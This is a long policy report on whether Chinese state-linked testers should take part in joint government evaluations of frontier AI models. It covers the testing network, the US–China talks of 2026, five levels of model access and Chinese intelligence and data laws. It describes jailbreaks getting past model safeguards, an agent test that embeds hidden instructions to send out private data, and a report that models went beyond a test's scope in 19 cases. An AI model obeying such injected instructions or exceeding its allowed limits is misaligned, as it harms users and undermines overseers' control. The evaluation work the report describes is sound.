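# Whether Chinese Government Evaluators Should Take Part in Joint Testing of Frontier AI Models

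## Joint government testing of frontier models and China's position in it

In joint government testing of frontier AI models, public bodies from more than one country examine the most capable AI systems, either by working on the same model or by using a common method. British and American testers began this work in 2024, and an international forum for it now has ten members. China, by most estimates the second AI power after the United States, is not a member. The dispute is over whether testers who work for or answer to the Chinese state should take part.

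### What a government test involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training on very large amounts of text and other data produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, modify it and remove its protections. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and test these open-weight models without asking permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, so outside testers, including governments, normally send requests to the model and study its responses.

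An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Governments care most about abilities that a malicious user could use to cause harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. As safeguards, developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that block dangerous questions or answers.

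A model that refuses a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it, so a test that records only refusals measures the model's safeguards, not its underlying knowledge. Testers who want to measure full capability therefore ask for safeguards-off access, meaning a version of the model whose refusals and filters the developer has removed or reduced. They also need skill in elicitation, the use of prompting, tools and extra training to draw out a model's best performance, because poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

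Developers can also let outside testers use a model before its release, which gives a government early notice of a danger and gives the company a chance to fix it. But this exposes an unreleased commercial product, sometimes with its safeguards turned off, to people the company does not employ, and most of the argument about China concerns this exposure.

In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of an early joint test. Before the US company Anthropic released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, the institutes tested it on tasks in biology, cyberattack and software development, and then tried to get past its safeguards. The American testers used publicly available jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse) and usually got answers that the safeguards should have blocked.

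### The Network and the testing bodies

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the European Union. China attended the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, but it has never belonged to the Network.

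The network changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, dropping the word "safety". The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presenting it as part of a renewed focus on the science of measurement, and said that the UK would become Network Coordinator. The members' joint work is now fairly technical, judging by the principles they had agreed by February 2026, which the UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, state their uncertainties, and bear in mind that safeguards may work differently from one language to another.

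The members did not agree on how much evaluators should disclose, a question that bears directly on any Chinese role. Openness about methods builds confidence in a result, but a detailed account of how a tester drew a dangerous ability out of a model may help someone else do the same. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute later argued for the greatest possible transparency about the purpose and method of a test, except for sensitive material, namely test data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber hazards and what testers have learned about jailbreaks.

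The same post announced the Network's first guidance document, which the members completed around their 2026 meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators (testers independent of the developer) and covers choosing benchmarks, comparing results across tests, elicitation, and keeping logs. The members plan to turn next to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They have also run joint testing exercises.

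Much of the Network's written work is public, so a tester in Beijing can already read it. Joining the Network does not by itself give a country access to any company's unreleased models. Developers grant pre-release access to particular governments through voluntary agreements, so a country could have either membership or access without the other.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, is one of the two national bodies that matter most on the Western side. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in early 2025. It tests frontier models, often before release, and carries out the UK's role as coordinator of the Network.

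Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Some reports from late 2026 use a newer name, CAISSI. CAISI tests American models by agreement with their developers. It has also tested Chinese open-weight models, which didn't require anyone's consent.

China has no single body of the same kind. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025. It is a coalition of Chinese institutions, and its organisers present it abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its members' ties to the state vary, so a foreign government that received a proposal from CnAISDA would have to ask which member would send the testers.

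### The US–China talks of 2026

While the Network worked without China, Washington and Beijing opened a separate channel. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the first two meetings together produced tariff cuts, a longer trade truce and an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. The May summit led to a Board of Trade, while the specific terms on AI date from September.

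On Sunday 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not cover export controls on chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Four days later, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry described the exchange as the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it under their existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent's counterpart was Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Both men are economic officials, and neither oversees a testing laboratory.

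The summit produced two commitments, which the White House published late on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists them as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which is due to meet next by November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. China's foreign ministry gave much the same account, differing mostly in vocabulary because Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence". Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash would qualify, and who would staff each end of the channel. He was speaking to the news agency AFP, and The Straits Times carried his comments in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

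Testing was not prominent on the Chinese agenda for November's AI dialogue with the United States. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account close to the state broadcaster, named three subjects: a shared grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and the place of AI governance in the wider relationship, with other countries' voices heard. Shared risk grading does lead towards testing eventually, because two governments that want to agree on which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control will need a common way of observing it.

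The American side was the first to raise testing publicly. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit body in New York, that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times (2026) reported the speech in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Bessent also spoke of a direct channel for alerts and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. His remark about best practices is the closest either government has publicly come to discussing joint testing.

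In the week of the Shenzhen summit, VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, relayed a Reuters report that the emergency mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides had so far relied on direct contact between senior officials. On 16 November, in the same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

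Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for closer communication and coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or testing. Bessent told the television network CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that a human must always be involved in major military decisions, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best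 defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks. Ten days earlier he had offered to exchange testing practices, so any request for joint testing will meet both willingness to cooperate and suspicion of Chinese models in Washington.

It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report, said that both sides had confirmed it for November 27. Three days before that date, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still treated the session as forthcoming and proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The latest account, from December, is *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, a summary of *South China Morning Post* reporting in the Indian newspaper Free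 Press Journal. It describes the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear, and adds that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the issue in Shenzhen.

The lack of a meeting in Shenzhen does not settle the matter, because the reported date fell eight days after the summit. A session may have gone ahead quietly, perhaps at a lower level. But a first regular session would be an easy success for both governments to announce, so the silence counts somewhat against it. It is also doubtful that the channel is operating. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, was still urging the two sides to put it into practice by agreeing on what an AI accident is and which ones they must report. As of December 2026, both commitments are best read as existing on paper, with no public proof that either is in operation. Trump and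 Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Methods, models and the question to be decided

Everything Bessent announced could happen without Chinese testers evaluating an American model or American testers a Chinese one. Exchanging test methods means telling the other side how one chooses tasks, scores answers, elicits a model's abilities and records results. Two governments can do that on paper, and each can then apply what it has learned to its own companies' models. Testing each other's models requires somebody to provide access, decide whether the safeguards stay on, and accept that foreign officials will see what the models can do.

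The first activity carries some risk, for the reason behind the Canadian institute's exception. A good test of bioweapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge, and a good record of jailbreaks shows readers how to perform them. Still, the two activities differ greatly in what they expose, and citing the US–China dialogue as a precedent for admitting Chinese testers to American laboratories overstates what the governments have agreed to.

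An official in London, Washington or another member capital would receive a request for evaluators linked to the Chinese state to take part in joint government tests of frontier models, and would have to decide whether to accept it, for which tests and on what terms. The official can first define what the request covers, then examine the testers, the institutions that employ them and the Chinese laws that bind them. The next step is to estimate what the testers would learn from an unreleased model and what else they or their equipment might carry away. The official then has to check export-control law, get consent from the developers, who own the models, and establish what China would open to foreign testers in return. Before deciding, the official can also weigh the disadvantages of leaving China out and consider how nuclear rivals have measured each other's weapons together without revealing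 their designs.

"Joint testing" can mean anything from using a shared set of questions to spending two weeks with an unreleased model whose safeguards are off. This report has to define the term first because the answers to all the later questions depend on the definition.

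## Defining the request: which tests, which models, what access

"Joint testing" already refers to two different activities. The Network's members run exercises together to improve their methods, while Britain and the United States test particular companies' models before release. An official who misunderstands which one the applicant means will answer the wrong request.

### The Network's joint exercises

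The Network published three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025. The first was a pilot in October and November 2024, just before the Network's first meeting, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the US company Meta, with input from other members. They used three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers): school mathematics problems, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, and a test in fourteen languages that only the American institute ran. The mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but the members used them because they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

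The American, British and Singaporean institutes prompted the model in much the same way on the mathematics test, but Singapore scored it at 89.9% and the other two at roughly 95% and 96%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the testers then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found that the scores differed because their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed answers of different lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The reading scores also differed, but nobody had made a mistake. The American testers had spent longer on their instructions and had made the model reason step by step, and they scored it at 82.7 on a 100-point accuracy measure. Singapore scored it at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3.

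The institutes got comparable mathematics results from identical questions only after they showed one another how they had run the tests. Chinese testers would therefore contribute very little if they ran the same benchmark and reported only a score. If they also shared their code and logs, they would expect to see everyone else's.

The next exercise tested whether models' safeguards hold up outside English. It took place in February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Nine bodies took part, from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but none from the United States. According to the full account, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the testers gave two open-weight models, Mistral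 Large and Google's Gemma 2, more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks.

Human graders found on average 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of all. The exercise also tested a separate AI model as a grader, which disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 10.6% for Mandarin and 18.9% for Japanese. In the most common disagreement, the AI grader accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. All these figures come from a single run per language and a small pool of graders.

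The members tested in Chinese languages without anyone from China. Australia ran its own Mandarin test, and Canada's institute prepared and graded the Cantonese one. The Canadians translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but graded the answers by Canadian law and the customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer worked as tests. One concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. Graders who live under Chinese law would judge some of these cases differently, so a Chinese institute could contribute to this testing without access to any private model.

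The network's members had moved on to testing AI agents by July 2025, when the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) announced the latest exercise. The same nine bodies took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. In one, which Singapore led, two agents used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked directly for help with fraud. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. One agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the other about 23%. These low pass rates partly reflect competence, since an agent also failed some of the harmless tasks if it didn't complete them.

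The UK AISI led the other strand, in which British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles from public benchmarks. Doubling the amount of text that a model could process per attempt produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment turned up in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which summarises both strands, describes the exercise as the largest that members had run. The United States again did not take part, but the testers used CAISI's published version of one benchmark. A government can therefore contribute to a joint test without taking part, by publishing its code.

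The models in the pilot and the multilingual exercise were all open-weight and public. In the agent exercise, the hacking strand used open models, but one of the two agents in the fraud strand was closed-weight, as was one of the two AI graders. Seah and colleagues withhold all the names, but they report the developers' general statements that the closed models are multilingual, which suggests that these were released products with ordinary documentation. They don't mention early access. Every model in all three exercises was probably already available to customers, but an official who intends to rely on this should ask Singapore's institute to confirm it.

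### Pre-release tests

Governments get access to unreleased models through agreements with individual developers. Anthropic, for example, has separate agreements with CAISI and the UK AISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that each body tested several versions of the company's classifiers (filters that detect and block jailbreaks) on models such as Claude Opus 4 before deployment. Microsoft, Google and xAI have since agreed to pre-deployment testing by the same two bodies, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

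Two governments with access to the same model can coordinate their tests. The British and American institutes did so under a memorandum of understanding on joint testing, for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then for o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers cyberattack, biology, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests, which they call "separate but complementary", and OpenAI received the findings before release.

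The American testers found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British testers used 47 challenges, 32 of which they had written privately. On the apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The UK published nothing on biology. A foreign partner in a test like this might therefore be exposed to unpublished test questions and intelligence-agency expertise as well as the company's product.

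The institutes describe the duration only as "a limited period" and add that more time and resources could have widened the findings. Their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes how they used a similar window. Staff ran trial versions of the tests, looked for faults that might have held the model back, and adjusted the prompts and environments. They then ran the full set and reviewed the results. A team that arrived without working tests would spend much of the window on preparation.

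A "joint" pre-release test involves less shared work than the name suggests. In the Network's pilot, three institutes ran the same questions and reconciled their answers, whereas in the o1 test, two institutes examined the same model in parallel and compared findings. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) classes US–UK joint testing as collaboration, in which parties pursue a shared goal together, rather than coordination, in which they pursue common goals independently. Chinese and Western institutes could coordinate by each testing its own country's models with a common method, without giving each other access to the models.

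Even a close ally can lose access to pre-release testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, September 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to give the UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Five levels of access

The table sorts the possible requests by how much of a model the testers can reach. The rest of the argument uses these numbers.

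| Level | What a tester needs | Who must agree | Does a multilateral body do it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange of methods | Documents, meetings, and staff who can apply the methods at home | The governments involved; nobody, for published methods | Yes, the Network |
| 2. Joint tests of open-weight models | Computers that can run the model, common tasks and grading rules, and a way to compare code and logs | The participating institutes | Yes, in all three Network exercises |
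| 3. Tests of released closed models through the ordinary interface | A customer account and money for many queries | The institutes, and the developer through its terms of service | Probably, in the Network's agent exercise |
| 4. Pre-release access with safeguards on | A private connection to the model and tests that are ready to run | The developer, and any government whose export rules apply | No; Britain and the United States do it as a pair |
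| 5. Pre-release access with safeguards off | Everything in level 4, plus a special version of the model, specialists in the hazard and a sealed test environment | The developer, and any government whose export rules or secret test material are involved | No; single national institutes do it |

Level 1 covers the exchange of testing practices that Bessent offered China in November 2026. Some test material is itself hazardous, so a level 1 request should list the documents and datasets to be exchanged. If it doesn't, the official should assume that the applicant may later ask for the hazardous ones.

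Since the weights at level 2 are already public, the risk comes from the subject of the test and what the partners teach each other. Testing an open model on school mathematics or on hacking puzzles is level 2 work, but in the hacking strand the partners learned how to set up an agent to perform at its best, and that knowledge carries over to other models. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure, which matters once institutes start running each other's code.

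Level 3 testers have the same access as a paying customer, with the safeguards on, and the developer can watch their queries. Western governments already test Chinese models in much this way. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish as open-weight by 27 July. The two institutes appear to have tested it between those dates, presumably through Moonshot's public service. The UK AISI intended to test it again once the weights were out, as it had tested the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model can therefore move from level 3 to level 2 in under two weeks, so a request should state the model's status on the day of the test.

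The difference between levels 4 and 5 is whether the model will refuse. Level 4 testers try to break protections that are switched on, as the institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If they succeed, they know a working attack on a product that is about to reach the public. Level 5 testers don't have to break protections, because their version of the model follows instructions without the usual refusals. According to the British law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave the UK AISI such "helpful-only" variants for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. The firm adds that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities and that OpenAI's fixes included changes to the product and its filters.

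A request to test a released model without its safeguards fits none of the five definitions exactly, but it belongs at level 5 whatever the release date, because customers can't buy the model in that form. In July 2026, for example, the UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, with its cyber filters disabled and with live internet access. OpenAI has reported that models in this evaluation went beyond the scope of the test in 19 cases, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another laboratory's models. These incidents also explain why the table lists a sealed environment. Testers at this level have to contain the model as well as question it, and an experienced institute with a cooperative developer didn't fully manage that.

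Transferring a model's weights goes beyond all five levels of access. At level 5 the developer can still cut the connection, limit the number of queries and log what the testers asked. Someone with a copy of the weights can work without any of those limits and cannot be made to give the knowledge back. Developers of open-weight models have already accepted this loss of control. For closed models, no proposal for joint testing requires transferring the weights, and officials should not treat a request for them as a request to test.

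### Keeping the levels apart

Much of the public argument treats these levels as one proposal. A supporter of Chinese participation points out that the Network tests public models, that hazards cross borders and that rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. An opponent answers that no sensible government would show an adversary an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Both can be right, because the supporter is defending level 1 or 2 and the opponent is attacking level 5. Confusing the levels could lead an official to refuse a shared Mandarin test of a public model for fear of stolen secrets, or to approve pre-release access because the Network's exercises went smoothly.

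Research on the subject is easy to misuse in the same way. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI may suit cooperation between rivals, so a supporter could cite their paper in favor of "joint testing with China". But they also warn that evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involves sensitive information that could leak to the other side. Their findings support much of level 1 but do not provide general support for levels 4 and 5.

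An official can grant a request at one level and refuse it at the next, although the levels are connected. Testers who learn elicitation on open models will be better at it when they reach closed ones, which is a reason not to share elicitation methods for cyberattack even at level 2. Opponents can also argue that an institute that has worked well at level 2 for a year will have a stronger claim to further access. This objection is weaker, because nothing in the Network's exercises commits a developer to open an unreleased model, and a developer refused even the UK AISI, the Network's own coordinator, access to Mythos 5.1. If a request spans several levels, as one from CnAISDA to "join international testing" easily could, officials should return it to the applicant to be divided into parts, each naming the subject, the model and its status, the level of access, and the code and results that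 the partners would share.

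## Identifying the Chinese testers and the laws that bind them

A request that names the model and the level of access does not settle who would do the testing. CnAISDA had no testers of its own in 2025, so naming it alone would not identify them. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it had no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

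### CnAISDA's members

Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China in international discussions and advise the government, and that it is not well structured to test frontier models independently. Its standing with the government is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced the association in Paris, wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish which department gave the support. They suggest it may have been the state planning commission. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, found no clear sign that CnAISDA is a government office. But some of its members are under ministries, and all are subject to state supervision.

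DigiChina lists eight members of CnAISDA, none of them a private company. Two belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). One, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a think tank that evaluates AI models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), has done little work on AI. It coordinates more than twenty industry organisations, including the semiconductor association, and one of its arms offers testing services to the military industry. A proposal made under the CnAISDA name could therefore bring in testers with military ties.

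The strongest technical candidates are probably Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the Shanghai laboratory runs a widely used evaluation platform called OpenCompass. The laboratory also built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that includes requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. But its main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry, and BAAI also develops advanced AI, so a tester from either would work for an organisation with an interest in learning how a rival's model performs. BAAI is also on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it.

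### Candidates outside the association

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is not among the eight members, although its director, Zeng Yi, also holds a post at a member institution. Beijing-AISI works for the Beijing municipality and appears to evaluate Chinese models. The standards committee TC260 wrote a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and a technical standard for testing the output of generative AI. IAPS notes that an early version of the standard mentioned biological weapons and deception by AI as long-term risks, but that the first draft of the more authoritative national standard left such risks out.

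The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and generative AI, and is also an office of the Communist Party. It oversees CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, which specialises in software flaws and network attacks. The national vulnerability database's weekly bulletin for 6–12 January 2025 reports that the database collected 260 flaws, 188 of which had no fix yet, and worked with CNCERT's branches on 557 cases in local government and other important bodies. The database also passed some findings to a state coordinating body.

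| Body | Kind | Relevant work | Authority over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT (member) | Part of a ministry | Model evaluations | Indirect, through an industry alliance that it helps lead |
| CCID (member) | Part of a ministry | Industry coordination, some military testing | Little in AI |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (member) | State-funded institute | Evaluation platform and hazard benchmarks | None |
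| BAAI (member) | State-funded institute | AI research, international safety meetings | None |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (member) | State-funded institute | AI research | None |
| Tsinghua and Peking universities (members) | State universities | Research and policy advice | Advisory |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (member) | Research institute under state supervision | Co-host of CnAISDA's launch event | None |
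| Beijing-AISI | Municipal institute | Some evaluation of Chinese models | None known at national level |
| TC260 | State standards committee | Testing standards | Through standards that regulators apply |
| CNCERT | State technical centre | Software flaws and network incidents | Operational, in network security |
| CAC | Party and state regulator | Rules for online services and generative AI | Direct |
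| Concordia AI | Private organisation in Beijing | Meetings and research on AI safety | None |

China's skilled testers mostly work in institutes that cannot give orders to companies or make promises for the government. The officials who can do those things work for regulators whose experience is mainly in controlling online content. Britain and the United States combined testing skill and government authority by creating new government offices. According to Singer and colleagues, China avoided favoring one existing institution over the others, which also left the Party free to change its mind. Several ministries already compete to shape AI rules, and a powerful new testing body would have taken some power from each of them.

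CAICT comes closest to combining skill with authority. It evaluates models inside a ministry and helps lead an industry alliance that published safety commitments from seventeen Chinese companies. IAPS recommends it as a partner on evaluations, though Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of Chinese institutions' evaluations is sometimes unclear. TC260 or CAICT would be suitable for an exchange of test methods. For hands-on work, Singapore has already partnered with BAAI on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A request for anything more sensitive would need signatures from both the Chinese testers' employer and a ministry that can speak for the state.

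### The National Intelligence Law

The testers will come under the same statutes whichever institution sends them. Of these, Western officials most often cite the National Intelligence Law, which China's legislature passed in June 2017 and amended slightly in 2018. A Japanese translation that JETRO, Japan's trade promotion body, updated in March 2026 still uses the 2018 text.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Under Article 5, the agencies that do this work are the state security organs and the intelligence branches of the police and the armed forces. Article 14 lets these agencies require "necessary" support from organisations and citizens. Article 16 lets their officers, with approval and after showing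 identification, enter restricted places, question people, and read or take away relevant files and objects. Article 10 allows the agencies to work both inside and outside China, so a tester posted to London may still be bound by Article 7.

The law also limits intelligence work. Article 8 requires it to follow the law and protect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak commercial secrets, and Article 27 lets anyone report an abuse. Under Article 28, someone who obstructs intelligence work can face workplace discipline, a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, with criminal prosecution in serious cases.

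These articles require a tester to provide information only when an agency asks, and they set no deadline. But the law gives her no court or independent official to object to before complying, and Article 7 forbids her to tell her foreign colleagues about the request, so the developer might never learn of it.

### The data, counter-espionage and secrecy laws

The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which includes a tester's notebook as well as a server log. Article 35 requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when the police or state security need data for national security or a criminal investigation, after what the law calls strict approval procedures. Article 48 sets fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for an organisation that refuses and 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for the managers responsible. Article 38 obliges state bodies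 to keep confidential any commercial secrets they learn in the course of their duties. This protects a foreign company against careless disclosure by a ministry, but does not stop the state from using the information itself.

Article 36 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. If an American developer suspected that test results had reached a competitor and sued in California, it could obtain evidence stored in Shanghai only with Beijing's permission.

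The Counter-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023, adds powers for the narrower purpose of countering espionage. With approval from a state security chief at city level or above, officers may inspect electronic devices and software (Article 25) and obtain documents and data (Article 26). When officers investigate espionage, the people they question must answer truthfully and may not refuse (Article 32). Article 11 requires the agencies to keep commercial secrets confidential and to use what they obtain only for counter-espionage, a stricter limit on use than anything in the intelligence law. These powers also cover foreign visitors, so officers could inspect the laptops of British testers in Shanghai.

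The same law affects what Chinese testers can tell their partners. Article 4 defines espionage to include illegally providing foreigners with documents or data "related to national security and interests", even if they are not state secrets. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology (Article 13). Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, notes that the revision kept the original broad definition. Article 64 adds "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if released. According to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, this category is mainly for government staff. CAICT's evaluators work inside a ministry, so they may well fall under it.

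A cautious Chinese evaluator could therefore conclude it is safer to report too little to foreigners. A partner who needed permission for each file would also slow the log sharing that joint exercises depend on. Staff with access to classified material need approval to travel abroad (Article 45), which gives the authorities a say in who joins a delegation.

### Newly found software flaws

In July 2021 MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on security flaws in network products, which include hardware and software. The rules took effect that September. Duan and Xie (2021), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain in a Chinese commentary that the CAC coordinates supervision, MIIT handles the overall management of flaws, and the police pursue people who use flaws for crime. They add that three groups have duties: providers of network products, network operators, and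 people or organisations that find, collect or publish flaws.

The rules are best known for a two-day deadline. Commentators disagree about whom it binds, but the better-supported reading is that it binds product providers. Paganini (2021), in *Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations*, wrote that independent researchers had to report serious flaws to the government within two days of finding them. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal practice guide, extends the deadline to network operators. But TechNadu's article-by-article summary, *China Introduced New Rules for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, places the deadline in Article 7, among the duties of product providers. *China sets new rules security vulnerability network products*, from the Spanish law firm Garrigues, also lists reporting to MIIT's platform as a duty of suppliers. For other people who find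 a flaw in a product, HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* quotes Article 6, which only "encourages" them to tell the provider.

Chinese practice has been stricter than that reading suggests. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program that much of the internet relied on, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the program and could fix it. Chinese media reported that MIIT then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. A Chinese institute's lawyers will remember the case and may prefer to report a flaw to the ministry even when the rules do not strictly require it.

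### Following one flaw through the rules

Suppose a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory is remotely testing an unreleased American model. At ten o'clock on a Monday, she finds a prompt that gets past its safeguards and makes it write working attack code.

She should tell the developer first, and immediately, because the testing agreement will almost certainly require it. Chinese law does not prevent this. The 2021 rules encourage her to inform the provider and set no deadline for her to do so.

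Whether she must report to MIIT is a harder question. If the two-day deadline applied to her, she would have to report by ten o'clock on Wednesday. The better reading is that it does not, because she is not the provider and the American company has no Chinese product that the duty could cover. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a "network product". Her institute may still file a report, for the reason the Alibaba case illustrates. If it does, a description of a working attack on an unreleased American model will be in a Chinese government database, possibly before the developer has a fix. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, traced a route by which flaws reported to MIIT reach bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security.

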